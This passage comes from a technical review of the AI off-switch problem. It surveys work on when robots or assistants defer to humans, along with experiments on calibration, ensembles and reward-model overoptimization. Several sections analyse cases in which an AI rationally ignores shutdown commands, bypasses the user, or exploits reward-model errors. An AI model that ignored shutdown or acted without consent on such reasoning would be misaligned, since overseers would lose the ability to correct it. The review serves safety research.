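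A robot can also lack the concept it needs to interpret an order. Suppose a heating system can be set to low, medium or high, and considers only two theories, that warmer is always better or that cooler is always better. A request for medium fits neither, so the system never carries it out.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this problem in simulation in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). Their robot uses a human's orders to estimate how much she cares about each feature of its actions, then does what looks best. When the robot's model included irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, but still achieved more than a robot that always obeys. When the model lacked relevant features, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes achieved less than a robot that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots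 too many features rather than too few.

However, they do not want robots to obey every order. They prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the human never makes mistakes. A robot with an accurate model of a fallible human can do better by sometimes overriding her. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues consider ignoring some shutdown commands a feature, while Carey considers it a bug. Ignoring a command is useful if the robot's model is right and dangerous if it is wrong, and a robot with a misspecified model may be unable to tell which is the case.

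Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys every order for the first ten rounds and checks how often an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to the action ordered. If the model has the right features, the two actions should nearly always match. If they match less often, the robot treats its model as incomplete and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they were not.

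Carey shows how a robot could pass the test and still be dangerous. Suppose the human can choose between a better action and a worse one, and the robot cannot tell them apart. The robot sees the human repeat what looks like the same action, predicts this perfectly and passes. It may then always take the worse action, which means ignoring every order to shut down if shutting down is the better one.

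### Preferences that behaviour does not reveal

More data can also make a misspecified system more confident. Suppose the assistant that tidies a drive has only two theories about the user's old videos, that they are all clutter to her or that they are all precious, and under both it assumes that she chooses wrongly 30% of the time. In fact she wants the ones that show her family. She goes through 100 videos, keeping 40 and deleting 60. If the assistant started out considering the two theories equally likely, it now puts the odds that everything is clutter at (0.7/0.3)²⁰, or about 23 million to one. When she reaches for the stop button to save the next video, the assistant treats this as another mistake.

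The designer might notice that 40 apparent mistakes are more than the expected 30, and let the assistant learn the error rate as well. Then "it is all clutter and she errs 40% of the time" fits the record exactly as well as "it is all precious and she errs 60% of the time", and more counts of this kind will never distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. In their terms, a "planner" is whatever turns a person's preferences into her behaviour, including her biases. For any behaviour and any set of preferences, some planner connects the two, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the preferences are. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

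Three explanations of the user's choices show why this matters for shutdown.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What it means if she presses stop |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the family videos | She chooses what she wants | The deletion is bad |
| To lose the family videos | She chooses the opposite of what she wants | The deletion is good |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit | Nothing |

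When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the preferences and the planner adds hardly anything to the program, so an explanation with the opposite of a person's real preferences is about as simple as one with the real ones. The absurd explanations are also among the simplest. A realistic explanation must include a lot of detail about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this last claim but do not prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

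Better calibration does not solve this problem. If an action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and the robot assigns probability q to the human choosing what she wants rather than the opposite, then waiting for her decision is worth q − 0.5. A robot that is sure she chooses what she wants gains 0.5 by waiting. If it relies only on her behaviour and on simplicity, q will be close to 0.5, so it gains almost nothing by waiting even though its doubt is justified. Checking its predictions would not reveal a problem, because the possible explanations of her behaviour all make the same predictions.

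Yet people judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation, and hope that a system with a few of these could learn the rest from data. A modest assumption might help a lot with the off switch. If designers build in the belief that people who press stop are usually right to do so, q starts above 0.5.

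People sometimes have no preference to reveal because they cannot compare their options. A person who faces the same choice twice may then reverse her decision. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that this makes her look irrational to a robot that assumes she can always rank her options.

Suppose she has no preference in one choice out of five and tosses a coin for those, but never errs when she has a preference. To the robot, she will seem to choose wrongly 10% of the time. If the possible gain and loss are equally large, it will stop asking her once it is more than 90% confident. If it knew that all her apparent mistakes were coin tosses, it would keep asking whenever she might have a preference and it was not completely certain what that preference was. Letting her say that she cannot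 choose would solve the problem.

Benavoli and colleagues also give a result that supports Russell, which they first proved in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). In their version of the game, the human sends the robot her preferences about some examples, and the robot learns her utility function from them. When she is fallible, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about that function. A standard neural network that outputs a single best guess does not do this. They do not claim that explicit uncertainty is enough to keep the robot under supervision.

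### A human who knows less than the machine

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real humans and robots, unlike the players in their game, may each know things the other does not. They warn that a robot lacking a key fact could choose an action the human knows would be disastrous. Garber and colleagues study what happens when each side has private information and the human is perfectly rational.

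In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant has code that works properly on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If the code runs, both receive the payoff shown here; otherwise, both receive zero.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
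| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff over all four combinations is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, her answers stay the same, but the average payoff rises to 1.75.

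The assistant bypasses the user because she sometimes has to refuse code that would have worked. Neither of them is overconfident or makes a mistake, so better calibration would not change this. If the assistant told her which type of code it had, she could approve exactly the combinations that work, and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed, or if the human already knows it.

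Giving the user only part of the missing information can make the assistant defer less. A second example has three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking. If she can see the whole number, it does best by running one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which letting the assistant send one extra message changes its behavior from always asking to almost never asking.

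They leave open how often such cases arise in practice, but they expect powerful systems to have a lot of private information, because these systems compute faster and may have more sensors. They also caution that the payoff may not capture everything people care about, so a policy with the highest payoff is not always desirable. For example, a user who wants to approve every change to her computer might prefer a policy with an average payoff of 1 to one with an average payoff of 1.75.

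### Agents that do better by not asking

A robot that waits both learns what the human thinks and commits itself to doing what she says. Neth shows that the difference between learning and committing matters when her answer may be misleading, because she might lie or deceive herself, or the robot might mishear her. In the second hotel example, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. If 2% of her answers are misleading, asking her and obeying is worth 39.68, while booking at once is worth 40. Asking her while staying free to ignore the answer is also worth 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. If she said no, the chance that she wanted the hotel would fall to about 16%. But she gains 45 on average if she wants it and loses only 5 if she does not, so booking would still be worth 2.8.

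All of Rob's probabilities are correct, and Neth grants that ignoring her is rational from Rob's point of view. His objection concerns Rob's prior, the beliefs about her preferences that Rob starts with. Designers adopted uncertain objectives because they could not write down the correct objective. If answers can mislead, whether Rob obeys depends on his prior, which is presumably just as hard to write down correctly. Neth borrows Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would turn the sky orange forever. If the machine is confident enough that people would accept this, and doubts that it would read their answer correctly, it goes ahead without asking.

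Designers could try to prevent this by making the machine believe that people never give misleading answers. Neth thinks this would make it worse at tasks that require understanding people accurately, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

He also doubts that every AI agent will value information. The off-switch result resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good assumed an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some agents might instead give extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people do, and such agents can prefer to avoid free information.

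Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and the human's answer is right 80% of the time. If the agent asks and does what she says, it has a 40% chance of gaining 1, a 10% chance of losing 1 and a 50% chance of getting zero. The expected value is 0.3, so an ordinary agent asks. A cautious agent might start from the worst outcome and add each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. It would value asking at −1 + 0.9² + 0.4² = −0.03, so it switches itself off without asking, which is worth zero. This is harmless because the option with a certain result is to stop. If that option were to carry on, the same caution would make the agent carry on without asking.

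An agent may also doubt its own ability to learn correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents will have to approximate it. Neth points out that if an agent assigns any probability to updating wrongly, then in some situation it does better to refuse free information. More accurate beliefs about itself would not remove this problem, because the doubt may be justified.

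Neth argues that nobody should assume such failures are rare, because misleading signals about preferences are common, and that even one failure could be irreversible. Designers could avoid building agents that are especially sensitive to risk. Neth considers this reasonable but thinks it has a drawback, because many people are sensitive to risk and may want their assistants to be as well.

Neth concludes that anyone who wants to prove that AI will defer faces a dilemma, because real agents may not satisfy the strong assumptions that make a proof possible, and weaker assumptions that cover more agents do not guarantee deference. He does not rule out that some set of assumptions could be strong enough for a proof and still hold for real agents, and he does not object to the broader idea of teaching machines what people want over time.

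## Experiments on neural networks under unfamiliar inputs and at larger sizes

Experiments can partly answer whether an agent's probabilities are sound. Researchers usually run them on tasks such as labelling photographs, where they know the right answer and can gradually make the inputs less familiar. These tasks involve uncertainty about facts rather than about what people want, but a system that defers to people would get its estimates from the same methods. The experiments help test two requirements for learned estimates. They must include enough uncertainty in the most confident judgements, and that uncertainty must rise with error on unfamiliar inputs.

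### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

In 2005, neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two possible answers. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of modern networks. They compared LeNet, an old five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Its expected calibration error was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet.

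Making networks deeper or wider worsened their calibration. Guo and colleagues offer an explanation, though they do not claim to have proved it. Training rewards a network for giving the right answer a high probability. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. This extra confidence carries over to new images, where the network makes more mistakes. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probability estimates got worse. A developer who keeps the most accurate version of a network may therefore keep an overconfident one.

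Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a single number T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of held-out examples. If one of two options has a raw score 10 higher than the other, setting T = 5 lowers the network's confidence from 0.99995 to 0.88. The network's answers stay the same. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's calibration error from 0.165 to 0.013, while a more flexible method that fits a matrix of numbers raised it to 0.255.

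Overconfidence is easy to correct on familiar inputs, but the correction applies the same temperature T to every input. With two options, it cannot change which inputs the network is most confident about, so it cannot lower confidence only on unfamiliar inputs. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the network receives in use.

### Calibration as inputs become less familiar

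In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested uncertainty estimates on images that differed from the training data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small photographs, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000. They then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. For every method of estimating uncertainty they tested, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased.

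The table gives the expected calibration error across all the distorted versions. A quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
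| Dropout sampling, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions but poorly for severe ones. On a third task, predicting clicks on online advertisements, Ovadia and colleagues simulated change by replacing some category labels in the data with random new ones. Temperature scaling then gave worse probabilities than no correction.

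Ensembles did best on most measures, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one. To check whether ensembles did better only because they contained more units, Ovadia and colleagues tested single networks with twice as many filters. These were no better calibrated than the originals under medium or severe distortion, so the benefit seems to come from combining separately trained networks. The two last-layer methods they tried did no better than ordinary softmax on many of the shifted inputs. Seven years later, Wilson and colleagues got a more favourable result for last-layer estimates using a different method.

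Even the ensembles were overconfident in some of their most confident judgements. In a genomics test, networks trained to sort DNA sequences into ten classes of bacteria were given a mixture that included sequences from 60 other classes, for which any answer is wrong. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, the best method was right less than 65% of the time. If a right action is worth +1, a wrong one −1 and a blocked one 0, a system that acts on judgements with 65% accuracy averages 0.30 per case. Waiting for a human to approve or block each action would raise the average to 0.60, even if the human errs 5% of the time.

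### Newer networks do better

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that calibration did not keep getting worse as networks grew, contrary to what Guo and colleagues' findings had suggested. Two recent designs that do not use the convolutional layers of earlier image networks, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated, and their calibration deteriorated more slowly as images became more distorted. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated on distorted ones.

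More training data did not explain the improvement. One convolutional network had a calibration error between 0.0182 and 0.0185 after temperature scaling, whether its initial training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues conclude that architecture matters a great deal, but they do not identify which feature of it is responsible.

They also warn that expected calibration error can mislead, because it depends on how many groups the evaluator sorts predictions into. For one family of networks, changing that number reversed the relationship between accuracy and calibration. Better calibration is also not always worth a loss of accuracy. They compared two networks that could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, and the other had a calibration error 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless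 the networks declined more than 70% of cases.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models tend to be underconfident on familiar images and become better calibrated or slightly overconfident on shifted ones. Better calibration helps a system that has to decide when to ask, but it is limited evidence of self-knowledge because it can occur without any change in the model's confidence. Suppose a model has 80% confidence on familiar images and is right 90% of the time. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 80% and its confidence stays the same, its calibration error falls from 0.10 to zero. A further drop in accuracy at the same confidence would make it overconfident.

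Artificial distortions may also poorly represent the changes a system encounters in practice. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles of these pretrained models were best overall.

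For a single model, calibration on unfamiliar images improved most when the recalibration examples included a few unrelated images, in this case pictures of textures. But improvements on unfamiliar images often made calibration worse on familiar ones. A system that defers would then request human input at the wrong times in everyday use, which may make developers reluctant to accept the tradeoff.

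Recalibrating a model on familiar data alone still fails under severe shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models trained on satellite images by adding cloud to the images. In one case with heavy cloud, the calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty depends on how similar an input is to its reference points.

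Newer networks have thus made progress on the second requirement, at least under moderate shifts. Their average calibration gives much less evidence about the first requirement, because it does not measure how often they are wrong when they are most confident.

### Why confidence can grow far from the data

One cause of overconfidence is the structure of many networks. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a classifier built from such units assigns almost full confidence to some answer when its input is far enough from the origin in almost any direction.

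The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the raw score for each class is a linear function of the input.
2. Take any input and multiply it by a larger and larger number. It can cross only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one and stays there.
3. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate. The class with the highest rate pulls ahead without limit, and the softmax function turns its growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

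With two classes and a lead that grows in proportion to the distance, a confidence of 0.88 rises to 0.98 when the distance doubles and to 0.99995 when it is five times as great, even though the network has no data there. Temperature scaling only delays the effect, because a growing lead divided by a fixed T still grows without limit. The theorem requires that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in the same region, and identical slopes would be very unlikely in a normally trained network.

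Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each score is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training points. Far from all the training points, the scores are nearly equal, and so are the probabilities. Hein and colleagues also prove this, which shows that not every classifier is highly confident far from its training data.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. It also does not cover transformers, whose attention layers are not linear within regions. To test whether the effect still matters for images, Hein and colleagues took random noise and multiplied its pixel values until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they brought the values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still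 received a confidence above 95% across four networks.

The CIFAR-10 network was also overconfident on ordinary photographs from outside its ten categories. Its average confidence was 0.95 on images from within them. This average fell on photographs of house numbers, as it must to meet the second requirement, but only to 0.80, even though every answer was wrong. A confidence threshold that sent the least confident 5% of familiar images to a person would have sent only 22% of the house numbers.

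Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by also training networks on noise images, altering each one to make the network as confident as possible and then penalising that confidence. The same threshold then caught 88% of the house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on familiar images. But on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those in CIFAR-10, the share caught hardly changed, from 28.5% to 28.9%. The training made the network less confident on images unlike its training photographs, but did little for photographs of unfamiliar things that resemble familiar ones, which a deployed system is more likely to encounter.

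### When larger models stop disagreeing

An ensemble can still give uncertain predictions far from its training data, but only if its networks confidently predict different answers. Kirsch found that this disagreement can shrink even though the networks have learned nothing new, an unjustified fall in estimated epistemic uncertainty called uncertainty collapse.

The clearest case is an ensemble of ensembles. A developer might train many networks to judge whether a user wants a particular file, with half ending up certain that the user does and half certain that she does not. The developer then randomly groups the networks into sub-ensembles, averages the predictions within each one, and measures how much the averages disagree.

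| Networks in each sub-ensemble | Disagreement between sub-ensembles (bits) | Disagreement within sub-ensembles (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The total stays at 1 bit because the networks have not changed. But as a sub-ensemble grows, its average gets closer to 50%, the average over all the networks. The sub-ensembles' averages become similar, even though the networks inside each one still disagree. A system that compares only these averages will find hardly any epistemic uncertainty. Kirsch shows that this measured uncertainty falls to zero as the sub-ensembles grow without limit.

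Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. (They are ResNet-50 models according to a figure caption, but a smaller type, Wide-ResNet-28-1, according to the text and appendix.) He grouped the networks in seven ways, from 24 single networks to two sub-ensembles of 12, and gave them photographs of house numbers. As the sub-ensembles grew, the measured disagreement concentrated near zero and gradually became worse at separating house numbers from familiar images. He describes this decline as modest but large enough to separate the best methods from simple baselines.

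Disagreement fell partly simply because Kirsch had fewer groups to compare as he made them larger. Two groups show, on average, only about half the spread that many groups would. Averaging within groups of 12 should have a much bigger effect, reducing the spread about twelvefold. Disagreement also collapsed in a small curve-fitting example where he kept the number of groups at ten.

Few developers build ensembles of ensembles, but Kirsch suggests that a single large network may itself behave like an ensemble. A wide layer adds up the outputs of many units, which might average out their differences. He calls this implicit ensembling. If it happens, an ensemble of wide networks is in effect an ensemble of ensembles, and its members will agree too much.

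To look for this, he trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits and repeated the experiment with wider and wider networks. He then tested them on pictures of clothing. The last column of the table gives the chance that a picture of clothing produces more disagreement among the networks than a digit does.

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Average disagreement on digits | Average disagreement on clothing | Chance of ranking clothing above a digit |
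|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 8× | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| 128× | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Disagreement on clothing fell by half, although the networks had no more information about clothing than before and could only answer with the name of a digit. They still became slightly better at telling clothing from digits, because disagreement on digits fell by about three quarters. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who had reported the effect in such networks earlier, found that detection got much worse when they trained the networks on CIFAR-10.

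The consequences depend on how a system uses the disagreement score. A developer might test the narrowest networks and have the system ask a person whenever disagreement exceeds 0.15. Average disagreement on pictures of clothing is above this threshold, but it would fall below if the developer switched to the widest networks without changing the threshold. Resetting the threshold on familiar images, for example to catch the 5% with the most disagreement, would avoid much of this problem. But the robot in the off-switch game has no such threshold. Its incentive to wait depends on the amount of doubt, so with the widest networks it would have less reason to wait, even though it ranked its cases slightly better.

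Kirsch recovered some of the hidden disagreement. From a single wide network he extracted ten smaller, overlapping networks, choosing them to be as different as possible while still performing well on the training data. Their disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained networks, but the smaller networks were worse at detecting clothing than the original wide network. For large pretrained image models, he skipped the step that averages predictions over different parts of a picture and treated the parts as an ensemble. With some models this gave a better guide to which answers to reject, but it made calibration worse. These results fit the idea of implicit ensembling, but Kirsch says they do not prove it and that other explanations are possible.

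### Errors that the members share

Disagreement can mislead even when it does not collapse, because networks can share a mistake. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied networks that process graphs, such as maps of connected points. Separately trained networks made very similar predictions and kept agreeing under shifts that increased their errors, which clearly fails the second requirement. Under those shifts, combining the networks improved the quality of the probabilities by less than 3%.

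*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to distrust the size of the disagreement between networks in an ensemble. If the training objective fully determines the final predictor, every network ends up the same and disagreement falls below the true epistemic uncertainty. Where the data don't determine the predictions, disagreement reflects the networks' random starting weights. Doubling the scale of those weights would quadruple the variance of the predictions, even with the same data. An ensemble can give the correct Bayesian answer if the developer draws the starting weights from a suitable prior and keeps training anchored to them, but the usual procedure does neither.

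Results for large language models are more encouraging. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divide a model's avoidable error in predicting the next piece of text into two parts. The visible part is the improvement from combining several models, which depends on how much they disagree, and the invisible part is the avoidable error that remains. Both shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. For one family of models trained on web text, the paper's fitted curves imply that ten times as many parameters reduce the visible part by about 31% and the invisible part by about 42%.

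Disagreement can therefore fall without the uncertainty estimate collapsing. Kirsch's wide networks disagreed less while their accuracy stayed nearly constant, but larger language models disagree less and also know more. On these figures, disagreement reveals a larger share of what the models do not know as they grow. Disagreement was also higher on specialised material such as chess games and formal proofs, in line with the second requirement. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how much of the error is unavoidable.

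Training several large models is expensive, so developers often make variants of one partly trained model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models disagree less the more of their training they share, and that this decline in disagreement follows a predictable curve. They expect the same limitation in ensembles made by fine-tuning a single model several times.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

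Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out cases to put a range around each new prediction, instead of trying to make the model's own probabilities trustworthy. It guarantees how often the range will contain the truth.

Suppose a network predicts the strength of concrete samples, and an engineer wants ranges that contain the true strength 95% of the time. She tests the network on 99 samples that it did not train on and sorts the errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 6 units, she reports every new prediction as plus or minus 6 units. When a new sample comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95 and therefore within the range. This holds however bad the network is, although a bad network will produce wide ranges.

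The guarantee covers the average over all cases. If 90% of cases are familiar and their ranges are always right, the ranges for the other 10% can be wrong half the time without violating it. The same weakness affects a system that uses conformal prediction to get a set of possible answers and might act without asking whenever the set contains only one. If that happens in a tenth of cases, all the errors the guarantee allows could fall in that tenth, and the system would be wrong in half of them. The guarantee therefore does not satisfy the first requirement by itself.

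Even the average guarantee fails when new samples come from a different source and the network's errors on them are larger, because the new samples are no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the errors follow a bell curve and double in size, a range that used to contain the true value 95% of the time contains it only 67% of the time. The system receives no signal that this has happened, because the width of the range comes from the old samples.

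*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested uncertainty estimates on seven datasets. On familiar data, four conformal methods came close to their target coverage, and the lowest coverage on any dataset was 0.946. Bayesian networks and ensembles also came close, though they don't guarantee coverage. Coverage declined under mild shift and collapsed under severe shift. At the most severe level, no method maintained its target coverage when it had to answer every case, not even a conformal method designed to give more weight to the most relevant held-out examples.

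### Learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs

A system could avoid many of these failures if it had a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs and asked a person whenever the detector flagged one. But such a detector is hard to train because it has to learn what is unfamiliar mostly from familiar examples. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) identify a condition that must hold before any method can learn this reliably, and prove that in some settings no method can. They add that the assumptions behind these impossibility theorems may not hold in some practical situations.

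Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, observe that detection works reasonably well in practice, although theoretical results are much more pessimistic. They explain part of the gap by distinguishing uniform from non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires a fixed amount of data to be enough for every problem of a given type, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the problem. Under the weaker, non-uniform standard, several negative results become positive, and they provide algorithms for the cases where learning is possible.

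Suppose a detector treats any kind of file it never saw in training as unfamiliar. If a harmless kind makes up one file in a thousand, the detector needs about 3,000 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it makes up one in a million, the detector needs about 3 million. The amount of data needed is finite for any given rarity, but no fixed amount is enough for every rarity. A developer who does not know how rare the rarest familiar files are cannot tell when the detector has seen enough. Until it has, it will mistake some familiar files for new ones, and making it less sensitive to avoid these false alarms will cause it to miss some files that are new.

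## Experiments on reward models learned from human preferences

Developers use reward models to train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes responses, the reward model scores each one by how much people would probably like it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A reward model with an uncertainty estimate is the closest existing system to the off-switch robot's belief about what its human wants. Because training searches for high-scoring responses, researchers can also test whether the reward model remains uncertain about the responses that the search finds.

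### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to choose between two responses than to grade one, so the training data usually consists of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links those choices to scores. If response A has the score r(A) and response B has the score r(B), then

Pr(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

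A prediction of 73% may reflect aleatoric uncertainty, because people split 73 to 27, or epistemic uncertainty, because the network has hardly any relevant data. To tell these cases apart, developers usually train several reward models and measure how much their scores vary. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied a pretrained language model, replaced its last layer with a random new layer that outputs a score, and trained the whole network on comparisons. They repeated this, using a different random layer and a different random half of the comparisons for each copy.

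Comparing raw scores can overstate how much reward models disagree, because the formula that predicts preferences uses only the difference between two responses' scores. One model might score two responses 2 and 1 while another scores them 7 and 6. Both predict the same choices, but their scores for each response are 5 apart. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this false disagreement with a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair summing to roughly zero.

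### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving tested their ensembles on people's comparisons of short summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. The averaged predictions were well calibrated. If disagreement among the members also showed where the ensemble lacked training data, it should have helped to choose which comparisons to ask people about next. The researchers limited training to 4,096 labels and, for each one, drew 16 random comparisons and picked the one with the most disagreement. The resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

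This might have happened because all the comparisons were equally informative, so they also tested directly whether disagreement tracked error. They trained one model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from that model, which let them calculate the exact error of every prediction. The rank correlation between disagreement and error, which would be 1 if disagreement and error ranked the comparisons in the same order, was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

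A correlation of 0.36 is of limited use for deciding when to ask. If disagreement and error were jointly normal, a system that asked about the fifth of cases with the most disagreement would catch about 37% of its worst fifth of errors, compared with 20% if it asked at random.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. They suggest pretraining several language models separately, which is much more expensive. They studied only one task, and disagreement may work better on others. But their test was also easy in an important respect, because nothing was searching for summaries that the ensemble overrated.

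### Why the best-scoring output is usually overrated

Reward hacking means scoring highly on a reward model by exploiting its errors instead of doing what people want. It can happen even if the language model has no information about these errors. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a language model writes n responses and a program returns the one with the highest score. That score tends to be too high because picking the highest score favors responses that the reward model overrates, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

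Researchers often study learned reward models by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and training smaller "proxy" models on its choices. As optimization for the proxy score continues, the gold score typically rises at first and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a similar relationship between the two scores for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Larger language models gained less from optimization than smaller ones, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same.

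*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion, and increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The results followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40% over this range. This suggests that adding data alone improves results only slowly.

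An ensemble of reward models can correct for overrating the top-scoring output if the models' errors are independent, but not if the models share the same errors. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 drafts of an email and has five reward models score each one. The drafts' true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each model's error also has a standard deviation of 1. The assistant averages the five scores and picks the draft with the highest average. The user would want to send this draft only if its true quality is at least 3.

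The table compares five models with independent errors to five that share 80% of their error variance, perhaps because they learned from the same data.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the winning draft | 3.55 | 4.40 |
| Average true quality of the winning draft | 2.96 | 2.39 |
| Standard deviation of the error, judged from disagreement | 0.45 | 0.20 |
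| Actual standard deviation of the error | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Assistant's estimate of the chance that quality is below 3 | about 50% | under 0.1% |
| Actual chance that quality is below 3 | about 50% | about 80% |

The assistant estimates the error of the average score from how much the five scores differ, then lowers the winning draft's score to allow for having selected it. This works when the errors are independent. The assistant concludes that the draft is about as likely to fall short as not, which is a good reason to show it to the user before sending it. When the errors are mostly shared, the scores differ less even though their average is less accurate, so the assistant lowers the winning score only from 4.40 to 4.30 and sees no reason to ask.

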